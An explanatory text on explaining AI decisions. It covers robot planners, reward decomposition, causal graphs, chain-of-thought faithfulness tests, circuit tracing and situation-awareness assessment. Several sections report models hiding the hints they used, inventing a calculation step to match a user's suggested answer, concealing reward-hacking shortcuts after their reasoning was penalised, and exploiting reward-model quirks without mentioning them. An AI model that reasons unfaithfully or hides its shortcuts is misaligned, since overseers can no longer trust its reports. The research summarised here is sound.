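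Suppose the person later finds out that the torso must also be low. They still don't know that tucking the arm lowers it, so they expect a separate crouching action, and the plan again makes no sense to them. A longer explanation avoids this by stating that driving requires a low torso and that tucking the arm lowers it. No other fact about the robot can invalidate this explanation. Chakraborti and colleagues call the shortest explanation with this property *minimally monotonic*.

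To find a minimally complete explanation, their program starts from the human's model and tries corrections, fewest first, until the robot's plan is the best one under the corrected model. They tested it on standard planning problems, with simulated humans whose models were missing random parts. In four problems about stacking blocks, the two models differed in ten places, and two or three corrections were enough. In four delivery problems, the models differed in five places, and four or five corrections were needed. The search slows down quickly as the models diverge. One of the block problems took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten.

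The larger difficulty is that the program must be given the human's model in the same formal language as the robot's. It also assumes that the person can plan as well as the robot. A hospital could perhaps prepare one model for nurses and another for engineers, but it would be guessing what any particular nurse believes. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on planning with people, still uses essentially the same definition of an explanation.

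All the corrections come from the robot's own model, so they are true if that model is accurate. Chakraborti and colleagues note that if a designer dropped the requirement that corrections match the model, the planner could produce false ones that made its plan look just as sensible. The nurse would be equally satisfied by a false explanation such as "The ramp is closed for cleaning." So people's satisfaction with such an explanation doesn't show whether it is faithful.

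### Splitting the value of an action by type of reward

Now suppose the robot learned its route by reinforcement learning. It got 20 points for each delivery, lost 1 point per minute, and lost 10 points for reaching the dock with less than 10% of its battery. Many such agents learn a *Q-value* for each action in each state. Q(s, a) is the expected total reward if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. (Later rewards usually count for slightly less, which this example ignores.) The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value.

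The corridor has a Q-value of 20 − 12 = 8, and the ramp has one of 20 − 9 − 10 = 1. These numbers say which action the robot prefers but not why. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, train the agent to keep a separate Q-value for each type of reward and to act on the sum. To compare actions a₁ and a₂, they subtract the values for each type c:

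Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

| Type of reward | Corridor | Ramp | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Time | −12 | −9 | −3 |
| Battery | 0 | −10 | +10 |
| Total | 8 | 1 | +7 |

An agent that plays a complicated game may have more than ten types of reward, which is too many to read at every move. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a *minimal sufficient explanation* as the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages, plus enough of the disadvantages to show why each of those advantages is needed. For the hospital robot, the explanation is "Taking the corridor loses 3 points on time but saves 10 on battery."

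The charger at the ward makes the explanation less helpful. With a charger, the robot would learn to recharge after using the ramp, so the ramp's Q-value would be 20 − 14 = 6. The battery penalty would be 0 for both routes, and the entire 2-point difference would appear in the row for time. "I took the corridor because it is quicker" is true of the job as a whole, but it would confuse the nurse, who knows that the ramp is the quicker way to the ward. Q-values are calculated on the assumption that the agent will act sensibly later, so a constraint that the agent always respects may add no penalty in its own row. The planner's comparison of two plans would have shown the charging stop.

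The separate values also have to describe the policy the agent actually follows, and some training methods don't ensure this. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested an older method, HRA, which trains each value as if the agent would pursue only that type of reward from then on. In a small grid with cliffs, monsters, gold bars and a treasure chest, the HRA agent reached the square just below the treasure and then kept walking into a wall until the game ended.

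The separate values revealed the cause. Taking the treasure would end the game, but bumping into the wall kept it going. After a bump, the value for gold still included gold that the agent could go and fetch, and the value for treasure still included the treasure. The sum counted both, so bumping into the wall always scored higher than taking the treasure, and the agent got neither. These values correctly explain the decision, because the agent acted on their sum, but they wrongly predict the rewards it would get. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that their own method, which updates every value according to the action with the best total, learns the correct values, at least when the agent stores them in a table.

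Two studies tested reward decomposition with people. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), 124 people with no training in AI watched an agent choose what to attack in a simple war game. Each person saw bars for six types of reward, saliency maps, both, or neither. After 14 decisions they described how the agent worked, and the researchers scored the descriptions. Only the group that saw both did significantly better than the group that saw neither. When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen the bars scored significantly higher than those who had not, and the effect of the maps was weaker.

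Eight of the participants noticed that the agent seemed paranoid, because it expected penalties for surviving that it had no reason to expect. The researchers had trained it with a method that, according to Juozapaitis and colleagues, learns values for the policy used during training, including its random actions. An agent that sometimes attacks its friends at random can expect penalties if it survives. This may partly explain what the participants noticed. If so, the bars accurately showed values that no longer fitted the agent's behaviour.

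The second set of experiments, reported in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022), compared reward decomposition with summaries that show an agent's behaviour at decisive moments. Reward decomposition was more useful for working out an agent's priorities. The summaries also helped when two agents' priorities differed only slightly.

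### A causal graph of actions and outcomes

"The corridor saves me 10 on the battery" still leaves out how the route affects the battery. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) shows such links in a graph, with arrows leading from each action, through its effects, to the rewards. Its main example is an agent that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. Supply depots and barracks affect how many soldiers the agent has, and the graph ends with the enemy units and buildings those soldiers destroy.

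People draw the arrows, and while the agent trains, a program estimates an equation for each arrow from the agent's experience, for example how much another depot adds to the army. To answer "Why did you build a supply depot?", the program follows the arrows from that action to the rewards and reports only the first and last links. For a why-not question, it does the same for the foil and reports where the two chains differ.

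In one case the agent had a single depot, and a user asked why it didn't build barracks. According to the equations, barracks would have been the right choice if the agent had had three depots. The program answered that another depot was more desirable because the goal was to destroy more units and buildings. The answer leaves out the number three, which is probably what a player would most like to know.

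Madumal and colleagues tested the explanations on 120 people in four equal groups. Participants watched clips of the game and could ask why-questions about them. They then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips, scoring 2 points for a right answer, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong one.

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal graph | 10.90 |
| Causal graph with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
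| Statement of which variable the action affects | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The group with the simpler causal graph scored significantly higher than the last two groups, but the group with the detailed one did not. Always answering "I don't know" would have scored 8, so the group without explanations had learned almost nothing from watching. Even the best group was far from being able to predict the agent. The explanations did not significantly increase trust.

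Someone who understands the task has to supply the causal graph. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) describes a method that learns the graph's arrows from data, but someone still has to divide the environment into variables first.

A more basic problem is that the graph describes how actions affect the game, not how the agent's network picks an action. A network that had merely learned to build a depot every two minutes would get the same explanation about destroying the enemy. Madumal and colleagues tested whether the equations could predict the agent's next action. They were right up to 94.7% of the time in StarCraft, but only 57% of the time for a simulated walking robot, whose continuous movements the method can't handle well. The high accuracy makes the StarCraft explanations more believable, but equations can predict an agent's actions well without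 representing how it chooses them.

### Explaining a reward function to people

Sanneman and Shah have studied how best to explain an agent's whole reward function, including every type of reward and its size. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) gives a practical reason for doing this. Some robots try to infer what a person wants from the person's behavior or responses, and the person can correct the robot faster if they can see where the reward function it has inferred is wrong. For instance, a nurse who learns that the robot gives no weight to noise at night knows what to teach it next.

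In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), Sanneman and Shah sorted reward explanations by the type of information they give. They showed people various types for simpler and more complicated reward functions, measured their workload, and used several tests of how well they understood the rewards. When the reward function had more features, people's workload was higher and they understood the rewards less well.

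Stating the reward directly was effective at every level of complexity. For the hospital robot, this would mean telling people that it loses 1 point for each minute and 10 for a low battery. But full or nearly full information about the reward was also associated with a higher workload. Abstractions, such as "The battery matters more than a few minutes", were second only to direct information in supporting understanding. With complicated rewards, they were also associated with a lower workload, and people liked them better.

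These results suggest that robots with many objectives should, by default, give the abstraction first and the exact numbers to anyone who asks. To understand why the robot chose the corridor today, the nurse also needs to know about the 60% charge and the 25 points for the trip to the dock.

### Recent work on learned policies

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that methods which explain an action by its expected outcomes more often describe future states (16 works) than future rewards (10 works). In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri, Russo and Inam (2025) object that a Q-value reduces the whole future to one number and so doesn't show when things happen. They explain an action by the sequence of outcomes expected to follow it. For the ramp, such a forecast could show a successful delivery after 4 minutes and a low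 battery at the dock after 9. The nurse could then see the problem, but the forecast is level 3 information and becomes a level 2 explanation only if it played a part in the choice.

*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) considers people who have given an agent feedback and want to know whether its new policy is better than the old one. It says researchers have paid less attention to this question than to how agents learn from people. It adds that even small mistakes in a reward function can cause unintended behaviour, known as *reward hacking*.

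*Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) applies the idea of a reward to language models trained on people's preferences between answers. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to score answers as people would. The method explains an answer by finding training examples that account for its high score. According to the paper, several different combinations of examples may fit equally well. The paper also assumes that the reward model rates highly any answer the language model gives. Training makes this more likely but doesn't guarantee it for any particular answer.

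### When the goal is a guess

For a planner, the 10% rule is a cause by the usual test, because if someone deletes the rule and reruns the planner, the robot takes the ramp. Deleting the low-battery penalty from the learned robot's reward function would not change its decision, because the robot used that function only in training, and the penalty may not appear anywhere in the finished network.

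An agent that keeps a separate Q-value for each type of reward compares those values when it chooses an action, so they are causes of its decision even if they are poor estimates of the rewards. Many other learned agents use a network that maps the state directly to an action. For these agents, an explanation such as "It wanted to save its battery" is a hypothesis about what the network learned.

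One decision can't settle such a hypothesis. In the example without a charger, the ramp is worth 11 points minus the battery penalty, and the corridor is worth 8, so the robot takes the corridor whenever the penalty is above 3 points. Only its choices in other situations can distinguish a penalty slightly above 3 from a much larger one.

The robot may also have learned to take the ramp in the morning and the corridor in the evening, whatever its battery charge. This could happen if its battery was usually full in the morning and low in the evening during training. Records of its behaviour might then fit "I take the ramp when my battery is at 65% or more" about as well as "I take the ramp in the morning". If somebody had drawn a causal graph that included the battery, an explanation based on that graph would mention the battery even if the robot was going by the time of day.

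An engineer can tell the two apart by charging the robot fully one evening and sending it to the ward. If it still takes the corridor, the explanation about the battery is false. If it takes the ramp, and the corridor on a morning when the battery is at 60%, the engineer can tell the nurse that the low charge made the difference. The engineer still wouldn't know whether the network represents the trip to the dock or has only learned a threshold, so the answer shouldn't include "because it wanted to get home".

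## Asking why a language model gave its answer

People can ask a language model why it gave an answer, which they can't do with the lender's formula or the hospital robot's network. The model will nearly always reply, usually in fluent and plausible sentences, but the reply may be false. Researchers can also look for the reasons without relying on what the model writes, by changing the numbers inside the network and seeing how this affects the answer.

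Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a language model that reads each application, writes a few sentences of reasoning and then recommends approval or rejection. For the rejected applicant, the model writes that debts of 30,000 and a missed payment make the loan too risky. The file also contains a branch employee's note, "I'd turn this one down," which the model's reasoning doesn't mention.

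### Two sources of an explanation

Researchers call the text that a model writes before its answer a *chain of thought*, and a model trained to write a long one a *reasoning model*. Each token that a language model writes depends on the tokens before it, so the chain of thought can be one of the causes of the answer. An explanation that the model writes after the answer cannot have caused it. Such an explanation can still be true, but only if something in the network makes it depend on how the model reached the answer.

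The two sources meet the four conditions for a level 2 explanation to different degrees:

| Condition | What the model writes about itself | What researchers find inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Names something that made a difference | Sometimes, but the text alone doesn't show when | Yes, if suppressing it changes the answer |
| Concerns one decision | Yes | Yes, one output for one prompt |
| Draws on the model | Not necessarily, since the text may only imitate explanations written by people | Yes, though usually through an imperfect copy of the model |
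| May be incomplete | Yes | Yes, and in practice it always is |

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines the faithfulness of a chain of thought as how far its written steps correspond to the mechanisms the model actually used. Reasoning can be clear and complete but still unfaithful. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores written reasoning for *legibility* (whether a person can follow it) and *coverage* (whether it contains all the reasoning needed for the output), and treats faithfulness separately. The lender's model could score well on both by deriving a rejection from the debts and the missed payment, even if the employee's note had been the deciding factor.

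### Editing the reasoning

One can test whether a chain of thought affects the answer by changing the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes how Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023 by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing it. A developer at the lender could change "debts of 30,000" to "debts of 3,000" in the model's reasoning and let the model continue from there. The recommendation should change if it depends on that figure.

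Lanham and colleagues found that models could still reach the correct answer after such changes, according to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024). This result is hard to interpret for a single case, because the model may never have relied on the sentence, or it may have corrected the mistake using the figure of 30,000 in the application form. The same paper mentions an objection by Parcalabescu and Frank that the existing tests can be seen as measuring whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not how the model works inside. The objection seems right about the steps between the text and the answer, but if the edit changes the recommendation, the developer has shown that the text was a cause.

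Newer models may depend less on their written reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., 2026), a study from OpenAI, found that as pretraining improves, models get better at reasoning without writing out the steps. A model that can solve a problem without the steps may still write them out, and a reader can't tell from the text whether the model needed them.

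### Planting a hint

A second test changes the prompt instead of the reasoning. Researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and an accurate chain of thought should mention the hint. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models could take an answer from a superficial cue in the prompt and then rationalize it.

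Yanda Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known version of this test on reasoning models, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

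These averages combine very different rates for different hints. *Lie to Me* reports that Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. This may be because a misleading hint conflicts with the rest of the reasoning, so the model has to address it in writing, while a helpful hint needs no comment. With differences this large, a single rate for a model is a poor guide to how it will treat the next prompt. *Lie to Me* also describes a comparison in which three reasoning models were much more faithful than similar models without reasoning training, but that study used only one kind of hint, in which the user suggests an answer.

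The lender can run the same test on the rejected applicant. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the lender needs several runs with the note and several without it. Suppose the model rejects the applicant in 18 of 20 runs with the note and in 4 of 20 without it. Then the note greatly raised the chance of rejection, and an explanation that cites only the debts and the missed payment leaves out an important cause.

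Level 2 explanations are allowed to be incomplete, so the model's reasoning can still answer an applicant who wants to know what in their finances counted against them, if the debts and the missed payment were causes too. Perhaps the model would have approved an applicant with no debts despite the note. But the reasoning doesn't answer an applicant who asks why the model rejected them when it usually approves people with the same finances, because the reason is the note. The hint test checks only one contrast, in which everything except the hint stays the same, so a model can fail it and still give true reasons for a different contrast.

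Planted hints are also somewhat artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* looks for inconsistencies in answers to ordinary questions. Suppose a model is asked whether Ana owes more than Ben, and separately whether Ben owes more than Ana. If it answers "yes" both times and supports each answer with a different argument, at least one of the arguments can't faithfully describe a comparison of the two debts. The paper found that reasoning models were generally more faithful than others, but still not entirely faithful.

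### Penalties for what a model writes

Training can weaken the link between a model's written reasoning and its answer. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to earn the reward without doing the task properly. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

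According to the full safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The penalty therefore probably caused the drop in mentions, although both findings come from a small run that was not part of any released model.

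The same thing could happen indirectly. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that some of the same weights produce both the reasoning and the final answer. If developers train a model to give answers that look good to a reward model, its reasoning may come to look good too, even though nobody scored it. For instance, the lender might reward polite, well-argued letters to customers and end up with reasoning that always cites respectable financial grounds. The paper adds that supervising the reasoning could have benefits, such as safer ways of reasoning, and calls for more research into the trade-off.

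### Tracing one answer through the network

To learn how a model reached an answer without relying on the model's own explanation, researchers have to look at its internal calculations. In March 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic published a method for doing this. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in October 2024. The method produces an *attribution graph*, a diagram of the internal steps that led to one token of output.

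Single neurons are a poor place to start, because most of them respond to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore build a second network whose parts are easier to read:

1. **Replace parts of the network with readable features.** A language model has *attention* layers, which move information between tokens, and *MLP* layers, which process the information at each token. The researchers train a substitute for the MLP layers, called a *cross-layer transcoder*. Training rewards it for reproducing the layers' outputs and penalizes it for using many features at once. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active for an average token. (A feature here is part of the substitute network, and not an input such as income.) People label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, which might all be about Texas.
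2. **Correct the substitute for one prompt.** The substitute makes errors, so the researchers add the missing amounts back in as *error nodes*, which nobody can interpret. They also copy the original model's attention patterns for that prompt. The outputs now match exactly.
3. **Draw the connections.** With the attention patterns fixed, each feature's input is a simple sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error nodes.
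4. **Simplify the graph.** A program removes the parts with little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. The researchers then group similar features by hand.
5. **Suppress features in the original model.** If the graph is right, suppressing a group of features should weaken the groups that depend on it and change the output as predicted.

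In step 3, the contribution of feature s to feature t is:

A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t)

Here a(s) is how active s is on this prompt, and w(s → t) is the strength of the connection from s to t. Suppose a feature for "say Austin" gets input from three sources. A Texas feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 3 contributes 6, a "say a capital" feature with an activation of 4 and a weight of 1 contributes 4, and an error node contributes −1. The total is 9, and the Texas feature contributes the most.

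These numbers are invented, but the features come from a real example. The researchers gave the model the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". The model could have memorized this sentence, or it could have reached the answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. The graph contained both steps, along with a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

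The researchers then suppressed the features for Dallas in the original model, and it named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for "say a capital", its answer was no longer a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, the model answered "Sacramento". So a good level 2 explanation is "It answered Austin because it had identified the state as Texas". This names an internal step that affected this answer, and it leaves out the shortcut.

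Unlike the interchange interventions used to test causal abstractions, this method doesn't require researchers to guess the steps in advance. They can discover steps they hadn't thought of, as happened with addition.

### How a model added 36 and 59

At school, people learn to add numbers like 36 and 59 by starting with the units. They add 6 and 9 to get 15, write 5, carry the 1, and add 3 + 5 + 1 to get 9 tens. The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows a different method that uses parallel paths.

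One path handles the last digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature that works like an entry in a table of sums, which leads to "the sum ends in 5". Another path estimates the size of the answer by combining a number near 36 with one near 60 to get "the sum is near 92". The two results combine late in the network to give the right answer, 95, which is the number near 92 that ends in 5.

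Ameisen and colleagues tested the paths by setting groups of features to the negative of their original values. Suppressing the rough estimates of the two numbers weakened the path for size but didn't affect the path for the last digit. When they suppressed "ends in 6", the model confidently answered 98, which makes sense if the size of the answer was unaffected and the last digit now came from 9 + 9 = 18. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, from 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91. The tests are good evidence that the paths are separate, but weaker evidence for this explanation of how the last digit changes.

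Lindsey and colleagues asked the model the same sum in ordinary words, then asked how it had got the answer. The model described the school method, including the carried 1. The researchers also traced how the model computed the sum this time and found the same features as before, so it had not switched to the school method for the new wording.

The model's account isn't entirely wrong, because one of the paths does use the fact that a 6 and a 9 give a final 5. But the graph shows no carried 1 and no separate sum of the tens. The account fails as an explanation of those parts of the calculation, even though every step in it is correct arithmetic. (This fits the earlier finding that Llama 3.1 8B could add without its apparent carry signal.)

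Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned each skill. It learned to explain addition by imitating human explanations in its training text, and those describe the school method. It learned to add as training adjusted its parameters to make the right answer more likely, and nothing in that process required its method to match its explanation.

The account might have been true if the model had written it before the answer. The words "carry the 1" would then have been part of the input when the model wrote the tens digit, and a researcher could have changed them to see whether the answer changed. So when judging a model's explanation, it matters whether the model wrote it before or after the answer.

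### Tracing a chain of thought

Lindsey and colleagues also used graphs to check whether the model's written reasoning matched its internal steps. In one problem, the graph showed that the model worked out the square root of 0.64 by finding the square root of 64, so this part of its written reasoning was faithful.

In two others, it had to work out the cosine of 23,423, which it can't do directly. In the first, it wrote that it was using a calculator, although it had none. The graph contained no sign of a real calculation, so the model seems to have guessed. (The researchers could not rule out a calculation that their method failed to detect.)

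The second case combined the cosine with a hint. The prompt said that the user had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. To reach the final answer, the model had to multiply the cosine by 5. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as though it had calculated this. According to the graph, the model had got 0.8 by dividing the suggested answer by 5.

Suppressing the features for "4", "5" and "divide by 5" made the model less likely to write 0.8. When the researchers suggested other answers, its reasoning always ended at the suggested answer. In the square root problem, changing the suggestion did not affect the result.

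A hint experiment alone would have shown that the suggestion affected the final answer. The graph shows how, and identifies 0.8 as the step the model made up to fit the suggestion. But the researchers chose a problem where they already had a good idea of what they would find, and they acknowledge that it was somewhat artificial. The graph also doesn't show why the model attended to the suggestion.

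### A reason the model had learned not to mention

In another case, Marks and colleagues knew a model's hidden reason because they had trained the model to have it. They first trained it on descriptions of supposed quirks of reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate. They then rewarded it for exploiting some of these quirks and penalized it for mentioning them. Asking this model why it gave an answer would be unlikely to reveal the real reason.

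Lindsey and colleagues found features for the quirks that were active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the topic. One quirk was a preference for poems followed by an extra verse about the poem itself. After the model had written a one-line poem, suppressing the features cut the probability that it would add such a verse from about 48% to about 12%.

When someone asked for the best soup ingredient in one word, the model answered "Chocolate". The model's goal of pleasing the reward model partly explains this, although the graph shows only a weak path from the features for the quirks. Stronger paths lead to chocolate from ordinary recipe features, such as those for herbs, which suggests that training had also built in a simple habit of mentioning chocolate whenever food comes up. But suppressing the features for the quirks changed the answer to "vegetables", so both the goal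 and the habit are causes. An explanation that mentioned only the goal would make the model look more calculating than it was on this occasion.

### What a model can tell about itself

Despite the addition case, models may have some information about their own abilities. Lindsey and colleagues found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that represent being unable to answer a question. These features are active by default when a person asks the model something. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan's, suppresses them, and the model then answers.

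By changing these features, the researchers made the model refuse questions it could answer and invent answers to questions it couldn't. So when the model writes that it doesn't know something, the statement can depend on an internal state that also controls whether it answers. Its account of addition lacked this kind of connection to the process that produced the answer.

Even here, the internal state may only be a guess based on how familiar a name is. In one case the researchers traced, the model recognized a researcher's name, which led it to make up the title of a paper by that person. It apparently treated a signal that the name was familiar as a sign that it could recall the person's papers. Lindsey and colleagues think more advanced models may have more sophisticated mechanisms of this kind. Until someone traces such a mechanism for a particular kind of statement, it is safer to treat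 a model's explanation of itself as a hypothesis to test.

### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues write that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases were chosen from these successes, and even for them, the explanations cover only a small fraction of what the model does.

Several parts of the method lose information. In a smaller model with 18 layers, the substitute network on its own predicted the same next token as the original for only 50% of test prompts, which excluded the easiest ones. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features reproduced the MLP layers' output with a normalized error of 21.7%. The error nodes make up the difference for each prompt, but a path that leads back to one ends there, and nobody can say what produced the error. In one example from the smaller model, the researchers could trace 61%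 of the influence on the output back to words in the prompt.

The graphs also don't explain attention. They show that information moved from one word to another, but not why. For the lender, a graph might show that the employee's note contributed to the word "reject" without showing why the model attended to the note and ignored a covering letter. If the decision depended mainly on what the model attended to, the graph may miss the most interesting part of the explanation.

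A more basic concern is that the substitute may reach the same output in a different way. Its output always matches after step 2, so the match doesn't show that the steps in between are the same. Ameisen and colleagues checked the steps by making the same changes in both networks. The effects were reasonably similar one layer after a change, but the differences grew considerably over later layers. They also compared the graphs' predicted influences between pairs of features with the actual effects of removing a feature, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. A connection in a graph is therefore good evidence of an influence, but each connection that matters to an explanation needs its own test in the original model.

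The tests also have a weakness, because the way they are run forces some effects on nearby features to agree with the graph, whatever the original model does. The researchers therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output, such as the switch from 95 to 98.

### Progress in 2026

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, shows how the substitute can misrepresent the original model's steps. It tests the method on a toy model that calculates logical formulas in known steps. The transcoder could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gave the same outputs. The penalty for using many features can encourage this, because a shorter description often needs fewer features.

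For the question about Dallas, such an error would remove Texas from the explanation, leaving only a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. The published graph did include Texas, and the swap with California confirmed it. But a model may use an intermediate step that its graph doesn't show. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* also presents preliminary evidence from real language models that transcoders that handle each layer separately sometimes give a very different explanation of the same behaviour.

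Other researchers have extended the method to new kinds of model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that take both pictures and text, and *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* (ICML 2026) to a model trained on protein sequences, where the substitute model recovered 82–89% of the original's performance. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe how teams from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have replicated and extended the original work on language models. Free software now lets anyone with a suitable open model build a graph and suppress features in it.

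A rejected applicant can't trace the model's internal steps, because that requires the model's parameters and a transcoder trained for that model. The lender could do it if it runs an open model. It would make sense to start with the easier test of removing the employee's note and rerunning the application, and to trace the internal steps only if the result is still puzzling. If two kinds of transcoder then give different explanations, the lender should suppress the features in question and see which explanation correctly predicts the new recommendation before sending either one to the applicant.

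## Whether people understand the reason they are given

A rejected loan applicant can misunderstand the lender's letter even when it gives the true reason. An applicant who reads "Your missed payment doubled the weight of your debt" might think they now owe twice as much. The lender can check whether the applicant understood by asking questions that have right and wrong answers. Sanneman and Shah recommend a method for this from human factors, the field from which they also took the three levels.

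### Listing what the person needs to know

The first step is Endsley's *goal-directed task analysis*. An analyst lists the main goals of a job and their sub-goals, then the decisions each sub-goal requires, then the information each decision requires at all three levels.

The engineer's goal is to keep the rover running. One sub-goal is to avoid stranding it without power, and one decision is whether to let it drive to the next rock. To make that decision, the engineer needs to know the battery level (level 1), how much power the drive will take (level 2), and whether enough will be left for the work at the rock (level 3).

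The analysis also implies that a test should leave out facts people don't need for their purpose. An applicant who wants to contest a wrong payment record needs to know that the missed payment was decisive, but doesn't need to know the pass mark. It would be unfair to call the letter a failure because the applicant can't recall the pass mark.

### Freezing the task

The second step is Endsley's *situation awareness global assessment technique*, or SAGAT. The person works through a realistic simulation. At random moments, the researchers freeze it, blank the screen and ask a few factual questions. They compare the answers with the true state of the simulation.

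Four of the experiments described below used SAGAT, and two of them show how much the questions can vary. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2021) tested people who watched someone play the video game Minecraft alongside a robot. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2026) tested people who watched recordings from a car. The table compares the questions from both experiments with those Sanneman and Shah suggest for the rover.

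| Level | Rover engineer | Minecraft robot | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is the battery level? | What is the robot doing? | What are the car's inputs? |
| 2 | How much power does the drive to the next stop need? | Does the robot consider how much wood is in the chest? | Why is the car doing that? |
| 3 | Will the battery last for the drive and the science task? | What would have to be true for the robot to mine cobblestone? | What would the car do if something were different? |

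Of the level 2 questions, only the one about the car asks for the reason behind a single decision. The one about the robot concerns its general policy, and someone could answer it correctly without knowing why the robot has just gone to chop wood.

A credit decision doesn't unfold over time, so the lender wouldn't need to freeze anything. It could take the letter away and ask the applicant what debt the lender had on record, why that debt counted as 60,000, and whether the lender would approve the loan if the debt fell to 20,000.

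Paleja and colleagues call SAGAT highly intrusive, citing research in which interruptions distracted people, increased their stress and made failure more likely. They therefore measured awareness in one experiment and performance in another, so that the questions wouldn't disturb the work. As a result, nobody can check whether the people who understood the robot best also worked fastest with it. Sanneman and Shah are less worried, and cite evidence from Endsley that SAGAT does better than other measures of awareness on several counts, including intrusiveness.

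The results also depend on how hard the questions are. *Using explanations to improve subjective experience of control* (Zhang, 2022), a master's thesis at Delft, describes a pilot study in which every participant got full marks at level 1, so those scores couldn't show whether an explanation helped. Zhang then made the task busier, hid some information until the participant pointed at it, and rewrote the easiest questions.

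### Why satisfaction is not enough

It is much easier to ask people how they feel about an explanation than to test whether they understand it. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), programmers' average trust score was 3.99 with full explanations and 3.41 with little or no explanation. This result is useful to a company that wants people to use its tool, but it doesn't show whether the programmers could say why the tool had objected to a particular piece of code.

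The studies pooled in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) show a positive correlation between explainability and trust, although their results vary widely.

Trust can rise without understanding. In a driving experiment, *Situational Awareness, Drivers Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (2019), the car gave some drivers a brief message about obstacles and others a fuller one. Both messages increased trust, but only the fuller one increased measured awareness, mostly because those drivers understood the situation better. Anyone who had measured only trust would have concluded that the brief message worked too. (The measure of awareness in this experiment, SART, is itself a questionnaire in which people rate their own awareness, so SAGAT might have given a different result.)

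### A car that plans through named concepts

Kenny and colleagues, including Shah, worked with the self-driving car company Motional to run this kind of test outside the driving simulator. *Nature* published their results in September 2026. Their system, the Concept-Wrapper Network or CW-Net, changes the last part of a car's planning software so that its choices depend on named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist".

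The original planner works as follows:

1. The car's perception software produces a list of the objects around the car.
2. The planner generates 146 candidate paths that the car could follow.
3. A neural network turns the scene and each candidate path into a list of numbers that mean nothing to a person.
4. A final layer turns each list into a reward, which is higher the more the path resembles human driving. The car follows the path with the highest reward.

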